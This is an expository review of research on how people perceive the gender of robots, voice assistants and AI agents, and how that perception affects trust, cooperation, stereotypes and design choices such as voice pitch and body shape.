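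Researchers who measure femininity and masculinity separately can still lose the distinction when they present their results. Participants in *Designing Robot Identity* rated one statement that a voice sounded feminine and another that it sounded masculine. But a graph in the paper places each voice on a single line from −3 for masculine to +3 for feminine, with 0 for an ambiguous voice.

Low scores on both the masculine and feminine scales are also hard to interpret, because the participant may have seen neither quality or may have found the questions silly. One paper in the 2026 review used four scales, for masculine, feminine, agender and ambiguous, and defined each term for participants. This format lets participants distinguish a machine with no gender from one whose gender is unclear, though it takes longer and relies on them to remember the definitions.

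### "Male or female?" and "how masculine or feminine?"

Researchers can ask people whether a machine is male or female, which is about its category, or how masculine or feminine it is, which is about its qualities. The answers can differ, just as colleagues may find a woman with a gruff manner masculine and still say she is a woman. West and Zimmerman draw a similar distinction between sex category and gender. People might likewise see a hotel robot called Mary that barked orders at guests as both female and masculine, and a study that asked only one of the questions would miss part of this.

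Participants may confuse whether a robot is male or female with how masculine or feminine it seems. Most robots have no sexed anatomy, so participants may call one male because it seems masculine. Or someone who has already decided that a robot is "he" may call it very masculine without considering how it behaves.

Scales make it more likely that researchers will confuse whether a machine seems female with how feminine it seems. A participant who gives a robot 5 on a scale from 1 for male to 7 for female may mean that it seems fairly feminine, or that it is probably female but they aren't sure. In the review by Seaborn and colleagues, six papers used one scale between male and female, and five used one between masculine and feminine. A later researcher could easily combine the ratings from these papers without noticing that participants may have been answering different questions.

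In a 2005 experiment that Perugia and Lisy describe, Powers and colleagues first had participants write whether the robot had a gender, and only those who said yes went on to rate how masculine and how feminine it was. Researchers can also ask people to explain their ratings, as Fadaei and colleagues did after every chat. The explanations showed, as the numbers alone would not have, that one participant's rating applied only if "we're talking specifically Man/Woman", leaving out non-binary people and other ways of presenting gender.

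### What people choose when they have more options

In *Exploring Gender-Expansive Categorization Options for Robots*, Seaborn, Pennefather and Kotani (2022) tested a wider set of answers in a pilot with 55 people in the United States. Participants saw pictures of four robots. They could rate each robot on a five-point scale from masculine to feminine with "neutral" in the middle, say that it had a gender specific to robots, or say that it had no sex or gender.

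| Robot | Type | Used the masculine–feminine scale | Robot-specific gender | No sex or gender | Mean on the scale (lower is more masculine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cody | Industrial | 19 | 31 | 5 | 1.9 |
| CHARLI | Mechanical humanoid | 32 | 16 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Bandit | Simplified humanoid | 42 | 7 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Diego-san | Childlike humanoid | 52 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |

Across all four robots, people used the ordinary scale for 145 of their 220 answers, or 66 per cent. They chose a robot-specific gender 55 times and no gender 20 times. The share who used the ordinary scale ranged from about a third for Cody to almost everyone for Diego-san.

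Cody's average of 1.9, which looks clearly masculine, comes from only 19 of the 55 participants. If the scale had been the only option, the other 36 might have chosen the midpoint, or given Cody a masculine score because they had no better way to describe a machine. Either way, readers would have learned that people saw Cody as more or less masculine, but not that most of them preferred to describe it in other terms.

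It is less clear what people meant by a gender specific to robots, because the researchers let each participant interpret the phrase. The option resembles Søraa's idea of mechanical gender, but some people may have chosen it only because the picture showed a robot. Participants who had never thought about machine genders might also have taken the option as a hint that robots have them. The survey software did not allow written answers, which could have shown how people understood the phrase.

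Even with the two extra options, the researchers couldn't interpret Bandit's average of 3.1. They thought people might have seen Bandit as neutral, seen it as a blend of masculine and feminine, or found its gender impossible to decide. They favoured ambiguity, but acknowledged that their options weren't enough to establish it. The extra options let people answer outside the scale, but didn't show why people chose its middle.

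Detailed answers about a machine's gender create a privacy risk. Seaborn and colleagues note that trans and non-binary people may perceive machines' genders differently from cisgender people, so someone could try to infer participants' own genders from their ratings. They recommend treating the data as highly sensitive, even when researchers haven't linked it to participants' identities.

### Whose perception a paper reports

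Researchers perceive a robot's gender too, and their perceptions can affect the results. The robot Pepper is a good test case because its body has mixed cues and people disagree about its gender. *What Pronouns for Pepper?* (Seaborn and Frank, 2022) reviewed 75 studies of the robot. It looked at what researchers and participants said about Pepper's gender and at less direct signs, such as the pronouns they used.

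People gendered Pepper inconsistently across the studies, sometimes in conflicting ways. Seaborn and Frank found little evidence that anyone had gendered the robot deliberately, and some indication that researchers had influenced how participants gendered it. If a team writes "she" throughout a paper although no participant has described Pepper as female, readers can mistake the team's perception for a finding about users.

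Researchers can also influence participants' answers through their own wording. If an experimenter says "ask her a question", some people will call the robot "she" afterwards, and a count of pronouns will seem to confirm that they saw it as female. Response options have a similar effect, since participants who see the robot Pepper as genderless can't say so on a form that offers only "male" and "female". To avoid this, experimenters can say "Pepper" or "the robot", offer a "no gender" option, and report participants' pronouns separately from the experimenters' own.

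The difference matters when reviewers combine results. In their 2026 review, Seaborn and colleagues excluded seven papers because they reported the researchers' own perceptions of the robots. Those papers may describe those perceptions accurately, but they provide no data on how users perceived the robots.

### Four steps, worked through for one experiment

Seaborn and colleagues propose that researchers work through four steps and report each of them. Researchers first set out the concept, meaning the terms they use and the theory behind them. They then define what "gender" means in their study. Next, they choose indicators, which are the variables that stand for the concept. The last step is measurement, which is how they collect values for those variables, including any manipulation check. Few researchers do even the second step. Perugia and Lisy found that 91 per cent of the 35 papers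 they examined did not define gender.

Seaborn and colleagues apply the steps to the experiment in which Askin and colleagues showed people a robot performing masculine and feminine actions:

1. **Concept:** The researchers drew on Simone de Beauvoir and later theorists who treat gender as something people do. This suits an experiment about whether actions alone can give a robot a gender.
2. **Definition:** They stated that "gender" meant masculinity and femininity, and not assigned sex.
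3. **Indicators:** They used participants' own ratings of the robot and their estimates of society's view. The first concerns an individual's perception and the second a shared norm.
4. **Measurement:** They pretested the actions and the robots, used consistent measures throughout, and reported all their scales.

The reasoning from the theory to the scores is clear enough for readers to tell that a high femininity score doesn't mean participants thought the robot was biologically female. The two ratings also fit the theory. If gender depends on social expectations, it makes sense to ask participants what they think those expectations are.

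Seaborn and colleagues call the study "solid", but both of its ratings used a single scale from masculine to feminine. Elsewhere in the same review, they criticise this format for oversimplifying gender and list the study among those that used it. The four steps make a researcher's choices visible but do not ensure that the instrument is good. The scale matters in this experiment because the researchers needed a neutral robot to begin with. If they chose the robot because its average rating was near the midpoint, participants might have seen it as neither masculine nor feminine, as both, or as one or the other depending on the person. Separate scales for masculinity and femininity, with a box for "no gender", could have shown which.

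## What a machine's perceived gender changes in users

Researchers mostly measure a machine's perceived gender because they suspect it changes how people judge or treat the machine. In the best-known early test, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) asked how little it takes for people to apply a gender stereotype to a computer. Forty people used computers whose only gender cue was a male or female voice.

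Participants responded in line with all three stereotypes the experiment covered: that women know more about feminine subjects and men more about masculine ones, that an evaluation counts for more when it comes from a man, and that a dominant manner suits a man better than a woman. After a tutoring session, for instance, they rated a computer with a female voice as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more knowledgeable about computers. The researchers hadn't deceived anyone about where the voices came from, so the results are hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

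Forty people is a small sample, and a later study found something different. For *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), Jones and Zellou gave 85 American students two short lessons from an app, one about love and relationships and the other about computers and technology. Each student heard a female voice for one lesson and a male voice for the other. Whichever topic the voice taught, its gender made no significant difference to how well students remembered the facts, or to how competent, knowledgeable, likable or helpful they found the tutor.

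The ratings could detect a social bias, because students rated tutors with a Spanish accent as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful. But the study doesn't show that the older stereotype has disappeared. For helpfulness, the combination of voice and topic leaned in the stereotyped direction and was fairly close to significance (p = 0.08). Ratings of knowledge, the measure closest to the 1997 result, showed almost no difference. The students could also read each fact on the screen, which may have made the voice matter less. Jones and Zellou suggest that gender norms may have changed, but they also cite a 2020 study in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likable and less competent than a male-voiced one.

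### Early experiments with robots

Powers, Kramer and colleagues (2005), in *Eliciting information from people with a gendered humanoid robot*, measured what people said to a robot instead of asking for ratings. The robot had either a male voice and grey lips or a female voice and pink lips, and it asked 33 people about dating norms. People usually explain less to someone who already knows the subject, so the researchers expected participants to assume that a female robot knew about dating and to give it shorter answers.

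Participants used more words with the male robot, especially women discussing the norms for women. (Perugia and Lisy list more words for the female robot, but this reverses the result in the paper's own abstract.) It is less certain that this happened because participants assumed the female robot already knew more. Perugia and Lisy also report that men and women each said more to the robot of the other gender. If so, assumed knowledge can't explain why men said more to the female robot.

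In *Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, 2009), a humanoid robot with a male or female voice gave visitors to the Museum of Science in Boston a short persuasive appeal, then asked them for money. Men were more likely to donate to the female robot, while women showed little preference. Participants tended to rate the robot of the other gender as more credible, trustworthy and engaging. The effect on trust and engagement was much stronger among men with the female robot. People were also more likely to donate if others had seen them shake the robot's hand, according to MIT Media Lab's *Persuasive Robotics*.

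Perugia and Lisy identify two later studies that repeated the design. Makenova and colleagues tested 36 people with a small robot, NAO, and the female version received more money. You and Lin tested 64 people with a different robot, changing its voice, hair and colour. Men found the female robot more credible, but Perugia and Lisy list no effect on donations. One of the two small studies therefore reproduced the donation result. None of the three teams checked whether participants perceived the robot's intended gender.

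Eyssel and Hegel (2012) showed 60 people only pictures of a robot head called Flobi, with either long hair and well-defined lips or short hair and less defined lips. Participants rated the short-haired robot as more agentic, meaning more assertive and goal-directed, and the long-haired one as more communal, meaning warmer and more caring. *Gender and Robots* (Widder, 2022) reports that participants also thought the male version was better suited to mathematical tasks and the female version to verbal ones. Bernotat and colleagues followed up with the drawings of robot torsos described earlier. Participants again thought the female version was better suited to stereotypically female tasks. They also trusted it more, emotionally and in its abilities, though the researchers had expected the male version to seem more capable.

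These are the clearest stereotypes in the early research, but the method may have encouraged them. Someone judging from a picture whether an unfamiliar robot would be good at maths has very little to go on except its hair. They would have better evidence if they had watched the robot do some maths.

### What 35 papers add up to

Perugia and Lisy reviewed 35 papers published between 2005 and 2021, with 3,902 participants in total. The researchers measured 132 outcomes, which Perugia and Lisy sorted into 17 groups. The robot's gender had a significant main effect on 22 of the 132 outcomes (17 per cent), meaning that the average result across all participants differed between, say, the male and female versions.

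Most of the 22 effects followed stereotypes, such as seeing female robots as more communal or as better suited to "female" tasks. A robot's gender had no main effect on any of the 15 measures of likability, the ten of competence or the eight of acceptance. A few other results conflicted. Participants in one study saw the male robot as more humanlike than the female one, while those in another saw the male robot as more machine-like.

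Even if gender made no difference, about 132 × 0.05 = 6.6 of these tests would be significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the tests were independent, the standard deviation would be √(132 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.5. The number of significant results would usually fall between 2 and 12, and would reach 22 less than once in a million times.

The real tests are not independent, because most of the teams measured several outcomes on the same people, and someone who warms to a robot will probably rate it higher on several scales. Two of the papers even report different outcomes from the same 58 participants. This dependence leaves the number expected by chance at 6.6 but makes very high counts more likely, because one unusual sample can produce several significant results. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the outcomes came from 33 studies with four outcomes each, and that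 the four were always either all significant or all not. Chance would then produce 22 or more significant results about once in 200 times.

So chance alone is still a poor explanation for the 22 effects, though it probably explains some. Selective publication may explain others, since researchers have more reason to write up a study with a significant result.

The absence of effects on likability calls for similar caution. Seven of the 35 papers had fewer than 40 participants, and a study that small can easily miss a modest difference. Counting significant results also ignores how large the studies and effects were. Nobody appears to have shown that making a robot male or female generally makes people like it more.

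An average can also hide effects that depend on the situation. Widder describes an experiment in which 84 men and 79 women preferred a healthcare robot when it presented as female and a security robot when it presented as male. These preferences would largely cancel out if averaged over both jobs. In Perugia and Lisy's review, 32 of the 132 outcomes depended on the robot's gender together with another factor, such as the participant's gender or the robot's behaviour.

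Several of these combinations involve a robot that is angry or uncooperative. In one study, young people with an average age of 11 found a female robot's appearance less likable when it showed strong anger, but found a male robot's more likable. In another, men liked male robots but not female ones when the robots strongly refused a morally problematic request. Perugia and Lisy connect both results to the expectation that women should be compliant. If they are right, a designer who tests only polite robots could find that people like the female and male versions equally, and miss a difference that appears when the robots refuse a request.

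Robots in shops, hotels and restaurants may be another exception. Perugia and Lisy added five studies published after their main search. Three were about service robots, and in one of these, customers reported more pleasure and satisfaction with a female robot than with a male one. People may prefer female robots in these jobs because they are used to seeing women do them.

Almost 90% of the papers in the main review compared only male and female robots, so they provide little evidence on machines without a gender. *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?* (Reese, 2023) reports research in which people responded to an autonomous car named Miuu and felt less attached to gender-neutral technology. Whether a machine has a gender may matter more to users than which gender it has.

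### Cooperating with a labelled partner

*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) tested the effect of a gender label instead of a voice or a body. In the study, 402 people in the United Kingdom played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player received 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator received 100. The points were worth money, so participants had a financial incentive to defect.

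After two practice rounds, each participant played once with each of eight partners in random order, four presented as humans and four as AI bots. An icon and a line of text described each partner as male, female, non-binary or fluid, or not identifying with a gender. The researchers told participants that the bots had learned the game from humans and from one another, and then had to "identify as" one of these genders. None of the partners existed, and software chose their moves at random, so any difference in how participants played must have come from the labels.

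| Partner's label | Cooperation with "human" partners | Cooperation with AI partners |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Non-binary or fluid | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |

Participants cooperated almost 15 percentage points more often with a female bot than with a male one, a large difference given that only a single word and an icon indicated the bot's gender. The gender labels ranked in the same order by cooperation rate for bots as for humans, except that the rates for non-binary and no-gender bots were about equal.

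Participants also predicted what each partner would do, which helps to explain why they defected. Those who defected because they expected the partner to defect were probably protecting themselves, while those who defected despite expecting cooperation were exploiting the partner. With humans and bots combined, exploitation accounted for 48.6 per cent of defections against female partners and 18.4 per cent of those against male partners. Bazazi and colleagues conclude that people extend to AI the habit of exploiting women and distrusting men.

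The reported percentages support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. Combined with the cooperation rates, they show that participants expected about 73 per cent of female partners to cooperate, compared with 40 per cent of male partners. When participants expected cooperation, they exploited female and male partners equally often, about 28 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent for non-binary partners and 31 per cent for those with no gender. Participants seem to have trusted partners labelled "female" more often than those labelled "male", but to have been equally willing to exploit the ones they trusted.

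Participants still exploited partners labelled female more often than those labelled male, in about 20 of every 100 games compared with about 11, simply because they more often expected a female partner to cooperate. These predictions may not be entirely honest, because someone who has decided to defect can make the choice look better, even to themselves, by predicting that the partner will defect too.

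Bazazi and colleagues also report that people treated female bots worse than female humans. Cooperation was 55.0 per cent with female bots and 62.2 per cent with female humans (p = 0.038), but this was the only one of four such comparisons that was significant on its own. An overall test showed no evidence that the pattern across labels differed between humans and bots (p = 0.49), so it is safer to conclude that the labels had similar effects on both.

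The setting probably made gender matter more than it usually does. Participants saw eight partners in quick succession and knew little about each one beyond its gender and whether it was human. A person who works with an AI agent for a month will learn whether it is reliable, and may then pay less attention to its gender.

### AI managers with and without faces

*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports experiments in which the machine had power over the participant. People solved an online puzzle in a group, and an AI manager then chose the "best player", who received a 50 pence bonus. The choice was actually random. Before and after the decision, participants rated the manager's fairness, trustworthiness, competence and leadership, and how much they would want to work with it or have it as a teammate.

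In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of the manager. It used "she", "he" or "the manager", and made the manager sound either confident and skilled or hesitant. The manager's gender had no significant effect on any of the six ratings. Whether participants had won the bonus affected the ratings most. The description of the manager's competence had a smaller effect, mainly among people who hadn't won.

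The second experiment replaced the description with a face. To make the faces, the researchers showed 152 people pairs of blurred, noisy versions of one face and asked which looked more like, for example, a highly competent female manager. They averaged the chosen images to produce a face that reflected how these people pictured such a manager. They also blended male and female faces to make ambiguous ones, then ran the manager experiment with 1,348 new participants.

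People rated managers with feminine faces as more trustworthy and more competent than those with masculine faces. The researchers had expected the opposite, a bias against female managers. In an earlier experiment by Cui and Yasseri, people had judged female AI managers more harshly than male ones after an unfavourable decision. The effects of the faces were small. Perceived gender accounted for about 0.6 per cent of the variation in trust and 0.9 per cent in perceived competence, after allowing for the other factors, while winning or losing the bonus accounted for about 7 and 6 per cent. Among people who lost, the face's gender had no significant overall effect on any rating.

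Han and colleagues conclude that a human face triggers gender stereotypes that a text description doesn't. This is plausible, but the two experiments aren't fully comparable. In the text experiment, the researchers compared participants by the pronoun in the description, which was randomly assigned. In the face experiment, participants disagreed so much about the faces' gender that the researchers grouped them by the gender each person perceived, which can bias the results. For instance, people who liked a face might have been more inclined both to see it as feminine and to trust it.

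A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the effects differ. The effects of the faces were so small that the text experiment could have missed effects of the same size. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving some participants a pronoun and others a face in the same experiment, then analysing everyone by the gender assigned to the manager.

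### Whether to match the machine to the user

The evidence doesn't support giving each user a machine of their own gender as a general rule, though designers might hope to do this to avoid choosing one gender for everybody. In Perugia and Lisy's review, 16 outcomes depended on the combination of the robot's gender and the participant's. Matching the two helped on eight and hurt on the other eight.

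These studies split evenly on whether people respond better to a robot of their own gender. Adults found a robot of their own gender less harsh, more humanlike and psychologically closer, but men found a female robot more trustworthy and engaging, and women thought a male robot more emotionally intelligent. Chance would tend to produce an even split, but we would also see one if matching the robot's gender to the user's helped in some situations and did harm in others. Widder reviewed 46 studies from 2018 or earlier and found the same disagreement. In one of them, people working on a sudoku puzzle preferred a robot of the other gender.

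The evidence for matching a machine's gender to the user's is stronger with children. They smiled more, played more and moved closer when a robot shared their gender, which fits the tendency of boys and girls to play separately. Results were mixed in one study, where children were in a better mood with a matching robot but younger ones showed more happiness with a robot of the other gender. Another team tested a female robot as a role model for 45 women learning to build a web page and found no evidence that it helped.

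The Prisoner's Dilemma results don't support matching a bot's gender to the user's either. Women cooperated with 61 per cent of female bots and 44 per cent of male ones, while men cooperated with 48 and 36 per cent. Both groups cooperated more with female bots, so matching would have increased cooperation among women and reduced it among men. There was no significant effect of shared gender in itself.

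Other differences between users may be more useful to designers than gender. Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions* describes research in which a service robot's gender mainly affected customers who felt they had little power. A restaurant matching robots to customers by gender would miss this, because women at the same table may differ widely in how powerful they feel.

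### Labels, voices and bodies

Comparisons between gender cues are indirect, because none of these studies tested a label, a voice and a body on the same machine, with a different group of people for each cue and the same questions for everyone. Perugia and Lisy found that changes to faces and body proportions were the most likely to affect people's judgements, while voices and names often made people see the intended gender without changing their other judgements.

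But studies of body cues and studies of voice cues also used different methods. Researchers tested torsos and hair mainly with pictures, and often asked participants about traits and suitable jobs. They tested voices mainly with physical robots or videos, where participants could also respond to what the robot said and did. The body may have had a stronger effect because bodies activate stereotypes more than voices do, or because participants looking at a picture had nothing else to judge.

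Labels also vary in how noticeable they are. Bazazi and colleagues showed the partner's gender on screen with an icon every time participants made a choice, and found a large effect. Han and colleagues found no detectable effect when a few pronouns in a description conveyed the manager's gender. The tasks differed too, but someone deciding whether to trust a partner is likely to give more weight to a label displayed beside the buttons than to a "she" they read several minutes earlier.

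Personality complicates the comparison further, because a machine's manner can seem masculine or feminine. In one of the service-robot studies that Perugia and Lisy added, researchers gave male and female robots either a cooperative or a competitive personality. People were more willing to use the cooperative female robot than the competitive male one, but because the two differed in both gender and personality, the result could mean that people dislike competitive robots. Robots that fitted the stereotype did no better overall than robots that went against it. In *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*, Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) also consider how personality stereotypes and a robot's masculine or feminine body together influence the roles people think suit it.

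### Perceived sex or perceived gender

None of these experiments can show whether people were responding to a machine's perceived sex or its perceived gender, because the researchers presented "male" and "female" in ways that could suggest both. People respond to perceived sex when they treat the machine as though it had a male or female body, for instance by assuming that a female robot is physically weaker. If they instead apply expectations about how men and women behave or should behave, they are responding to perceived gender.

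The type of cue doesn't settle whether people are responding to a robot's perceived sex or its perceived gender. Long hair, a form of gender expression, and a narrow waist, a bodily marker of sex, both made people think a robot suited stereotypically female tasks. This suggests that a sexed body shape isn't necessary for the stereotype. But as West and Zimmerman pointed out, people also use hair to judge whether a stranger is male or female, so participants could have inferred a female body from the hair and based their judgment about tasks on that.

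The reasons behind a stereotype are just as hard to separate. Someone who thinks the long-haired Flobi would be better at verbal tasks may believe that women are born with a talent for language, or that girls receive more encouragement to read. The first belief is about sex and the second about gender, but either would lead to the same rating, even from someone who doesn't think Flobi has a sex.

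Bazazi and colleagues came closest to isolating gender, because they told participants which gender each bot identified as and gave the bots no bodies or voices. Participants also cooperated more with non-binary partners than with male ones, although "non-binary" doesn't specify a sex. Their distrust of male partners could still come from beliefs about gender or sex, since "male" can refer to either and participants may have believed that men are naturally more selfish.

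The same uncertainty applies to the participants. Bazazi and colleagues asked them for the gender or sex on their passport and, separately, for the gender they identified with. They report 223 female and 179 male participants, which accounts for all 402, so these figures probably come from the passport question. If so, the finding that women cooperated more than men strictly means that people with "F" on their passports cooperated more than people with "M".

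A better experiment would vary bodily markers and gender roles separately. Researchers could build robots with broad or narrow torsos and give each kind masculine or feminine clothes and manners. They could then ask how much the robot can lift, which might depend on beliefs about bodies, and whether it should apologise for interrupting someone, which might depend on beliefs about roles. If the torso affected only the first answer and the clothes and manners only the second, people would seem to be responding to both sex and gender. Even then, the answers about lifting would be difficult to interpret, because a robot with a broad torso might really have room for bigger motors.

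## What designers can do about a machine's gender

The designers of a robot for a hospital reception desk have to give it a body, a voice and perhaps a name, even though researchers can't yet say how much its gender will matter. The designers can follow the gender stereotype of the job, reverse it, remove gender cues, mix them, let users choose the robot's gender, or make the robot less humanlike.

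*Analyzing Gender and Intersectionality in Social Robots*, from Gendered Innovations at Stanford University, includes a checklist of the features designers have to decide on: name, colour, face and hair, voice pitch, personality and field of work. Voice pitch and the shape of a face or torso copy average physical differences between the sexes, while a name, a uniform or a cheerful manner depends on what people expect of women and men. The table shows what each option might mean at the reception desk.

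| Option | Cues that refer to a body | Cues that refer to a social role |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the stereotype | High voice, narrow shoulders | The name Clara, a blouse with a soft bow, an eager manner |
| Reverse the stereotype | Low voice, broad shoulders | The name Daniel, a shirt and tie, the same eager manner |
| Remove the cues | Straight torso, plain face, text on a screen instead of a voice | The name "Reception", a hospital badge |
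| Mix the cues | Low voice, narrow shoulders | The name Clara, a shirt and tie |
| Let users choose | Several voices at different pitches | Separate settings for name and manner |
| Make it less humanlike | No torso, face or human voice | The job itself, which no redesign removes |

### Fitting the stereotype

It is unclear which gender stereotype applies to a hospital receptionist. According to *Designing Robot Identity*, people tend to think of receptionists as feminine and medical professionals as masculine, although each job employs about as many women as men. But in the earlier experiment with healthcare and security robots, people preferred the healthcare robot when it presented as female. Designers may have to ask patients what they expect.

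Even a good fit between a machine's gender and its job may not achieve much. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Hipólito, Winkle and Lie, 2023) describes an experiment in which Bryant and colleagues presented the robot Pepper as male or female and asked people how suitable it was for various jobs. The robot's gender made no difference to trust or perceived competence, even for jobs with strong gender associations, such as firefighter and nanny.

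The main experiment in *Designing Robot Identity* had a similar result. Its 273 participants watched videos of the robot examining a patient and changing a hotel booking. The robot's voice and clothing had no effect on how warm, competent or discomforting it seemed in either job, but participants rated the medical robot as less warm, less competent and more discomforting than the hotel robot.

In the videos, the medical robot gave the patient instructions, while the hotel robot took instructions from the guest. The researchers suggest that people are more comfortable when the human has some control. The videos also differed in other ways, such as a medical examination being less pleasant to watch than a hotel booking. Still, a hospital might do better to consider whether its robot gives orders or answers requests before considering whether to give it a gendered name.

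People also disagree about whether they want a machine to fit a stereotype. *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think* (De Cet, 2026) describes earlier interviews in which Swedish participants disliked female voices for cleaning robots because they reinforced stereotypes. Italian participants found female voices kinder and more pleasant for robots that assist people. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) cites a study in which people with stronger gender stereotypes were more likely to link female-looking robots with caregiving and customer service, but nurses and counsellors relied less on these stereotypes. A hospital's staff might therefore object to a robot that its patients accept.

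A reception robot also does more than one job, so a design that fits the gender stereotype for one task can conflict with the stereotype for another. If Clara has to tell an aggressive visitor to leave, for example, it is doing security work, for which people in the earlier experiment preferred a male robot.

### Reversing the stereotype

A hospital's robot receptionist with a low voice and the name Daniel reverses the stereotype that receptionists are women. If the hospital dresses it in a white coat, however, some patients may take it for a doctor, and it then fits the stereotype that doctors are men. This may not happen often. When participants in *Designing Robot Identity* saw pictures of a robot in a white coat and suggested tasks for it, only 12 of 64 answers mentioned medical work.

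There is some evidence that a mismatch can help. Hipólito and colleagues describe an education experiment in which people were more willing to learn with a robot in future if its gender didn't match the stereotype of the subject it taught. But this is a single result about learning, and it may not apply to a robot that directs patients to the X-ray department.

Designers can also have a robot challenge a stereotype aloud. Katie Winkle, who co-wrote *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, and her colleagues tested this in Swedish high schools. In their videos, a female Furhat robot encouraged young people, especially girls, to study robotics, and a male listener responded with sexist abuse. The robot then refused to respond, argued that gender-balanced teams build better robots, or insulted him back.

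Girls found the robot more credible when it answered abuse by arguing, while its reply made no difference to boys. In a follow-up with adults in Sweden, Japan and the United States, both women and men found the arguing robot more credible. Boys who had seen it argue were also less inclined to agree that girls find computer science harder, but the follow-up didn't find this effect in adults. The robot was female in every version, so these studies can help a designer decide how a female robot should answer abuse, but they can't show whether a male robot would have been more persuasive.

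Reina and colleagues describe a study by Galatolo and colleagues that had 400 participants and used robots that presented as male or female. The robots discussed either the shortage of women in science and engineering or the small number of men who take parental leave. Participants generally found the male robot more credible, particularly when it addressed stereotypes about men. They found the female robot less credible when it challenged stereotypes about women, and this effect was strongest among men.

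A female robot may therefore have most trouble persuading the people whose views it is supposed to change. A male robot might do better, but only by relying on people's readiness to believe men. Hipólito and colleagues add that the robot's gender had no effect on participants' first impressions in this study, and mattered only after they had watched it discuss stereotypes. The gender of the person it was talking to also affected the results. If the hospital tested Daniel and Clara only by showing patients their pictures, it could miss a difference that appears later.

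None of this shows that briefly meeting a male receptionist robot would change anyone's ideas about receptionists. Daniel would spend a minute or two with each patient, mostly talking about lifts and corridors.

### Removing the cues

Designers can leave off the bow, the tie and the name, but a humanoid robot still has a human shape. Perugia and colleagues studied how people saw the gender of 251 robots in the ABOT database, a collection of pictures of robots with human features. According to Hipólito and colleagues, people saw 115 of them (46 per cent) as gender-neutral, 98 (39 per cent) as masculine and 38 (15 per cent) as feminine. The more humanlike a robot was, the less neutral it seemed, a correlation that Hipólito and colleagues call strong without giving its size. Facial features also made people more likely to assign a gender.

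The 46 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the chances of making a neutral humanoid. If neutrality becomes less common as human likeness rises, most of the neutral robots must have come from the less humanlike end of the database, and a very humanlike robot would have a much lower chance of being neutral.

The correlation doesn't prove that human likeness causes people to see a gender. Designers who give a robot a realistic face may also be more likely to give it hair, lipstick or a jacket, so some of the effect could come from those additions. Either way, the hospital faces a similar practical problem. It may want a face so that patients know where to look, and arms so that the robot can point, but each feature makes the robot more humanlike and probably harder to keep gender-neutral.

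A neutral design can also fail without its makers noticing. *Designing Robot Identity* tested Quori, a humanoid whose developers had meant its body to be gender-neutral. The researchers gave it a face halfway between a masculine and a feminine one, and showed 93 people pictures of it unclothed, in feminine clothes and in masculine clothes. Each person chose the most feminine of the three versions twice, once with hotel clothes and once with medical clothes. Of the 186 choices, 92 were for the unclothed robot, 90 for the one in feminine clothes and four for the one in masculine clothes.

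Some participants explained that the unclothed robot was slimmer or had curves. These bodily cues remained even when the robot wore nothing that suggested a social role. The experiments with unmarked robots showed that plain humanoids more often seem male, but designers can't assume that every mistake will go in the same direction, so they have to test the particular body they are using.

Faces may be easier to make neutral. Reina and colleagues showed 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people nine computer-generated faces, three masculine, three feminine and three neutral. Participants rated each face on traits such as leadership and kindness, and on how much they liked it and would want to interact with it. The face's gender had no significant effect on any of the ratings.

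The faces had no styling such as distinctive hair or make-up. In the older experiment with the robot Flobi, longer hair and more defined lips were enough to bring out stereotypes. The two studies suggest that designers may gain more by leaving out hairstyles and lipstick than by adjusting jaw shape. But Reina and colleagues used only three faces of each kind, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

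Voice is the hardest gender cue to remove. Our hospital robot could show its answers on a screen, but patients who can't see or read well need it to speak.

### Mixing the cues

A voice may combine gender cues even if it can't be free of them. *Breaking the Binary* (De Cet, Obaid and Torre, 2025) reviewed 36 papers that used or studied such voices. Nineteen papers called the voice "gender-neutral" and five called it "gender-ambiguous", while others used words such as "androgynous", "genderless" or "non-binary". Only five of the 36 papers defined their term.

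De Cet and colleagues define a gender-neutral voice as one meant to avoid masculine and feminine characteristics, and a gender-ambiguous voice as one that blends them, so that listeners find it hard to identify a gender. They prefer "ambiguous" because they don't think anyone can remove gender from a voice completely, and because listeners may hear the same voice differently. Only about a third of the papers they reviewed tested how people heard the voice, so some of the "neutral" voices may have sounded neutral only to the researchers who chose them.

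The simplest way to make a voice sound ambiguous in gender is to change its pitch. One team lowered a woman's voice from 168 to 153 hertz, and another lowered a synthetic female voice by three semitones (the steps between neighbouring piano keys). More elaborate methods modify the speech software. Torre and colleagues averaged the numerical profiles that a program had learned from male and female speakers, then used gender-recognition software to check that the result was hard to classify.

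Changing only a voice's pitch, which leaves its resonance and intonation as they were, is often not enough to change the gender people hear. In *Designing Robot Identity*, 65 people rated six commercial voices whose pitch the researchers had raised or lowered by up to three semitones. Only one voice, Kendra, changed significantly in perceived gender. At about 125 hertz, listeners heard three of the voices as masculine, two as ambiguous and one as feminine. Kendra's middle range averaged 0.75 on a scale from −3 for masculine to +3 for feminine, so the "androgynous" version that the researchers later used may have leaned feminine.

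The studies in the review had mixed results on whether people like ambiguous voices. In one, 13 participants found a robot's ambiguous voice annoying. In another, 18 participants rated an ambiguous voice as more artificial and less desirable than a male one. In a third, 26 of 65 participants preferred the ambiguous voice to a gendered one, although few people have heard such a voice before. These voices also vary widely in quality, so listeners may have been objecting to poor speech synthesis.

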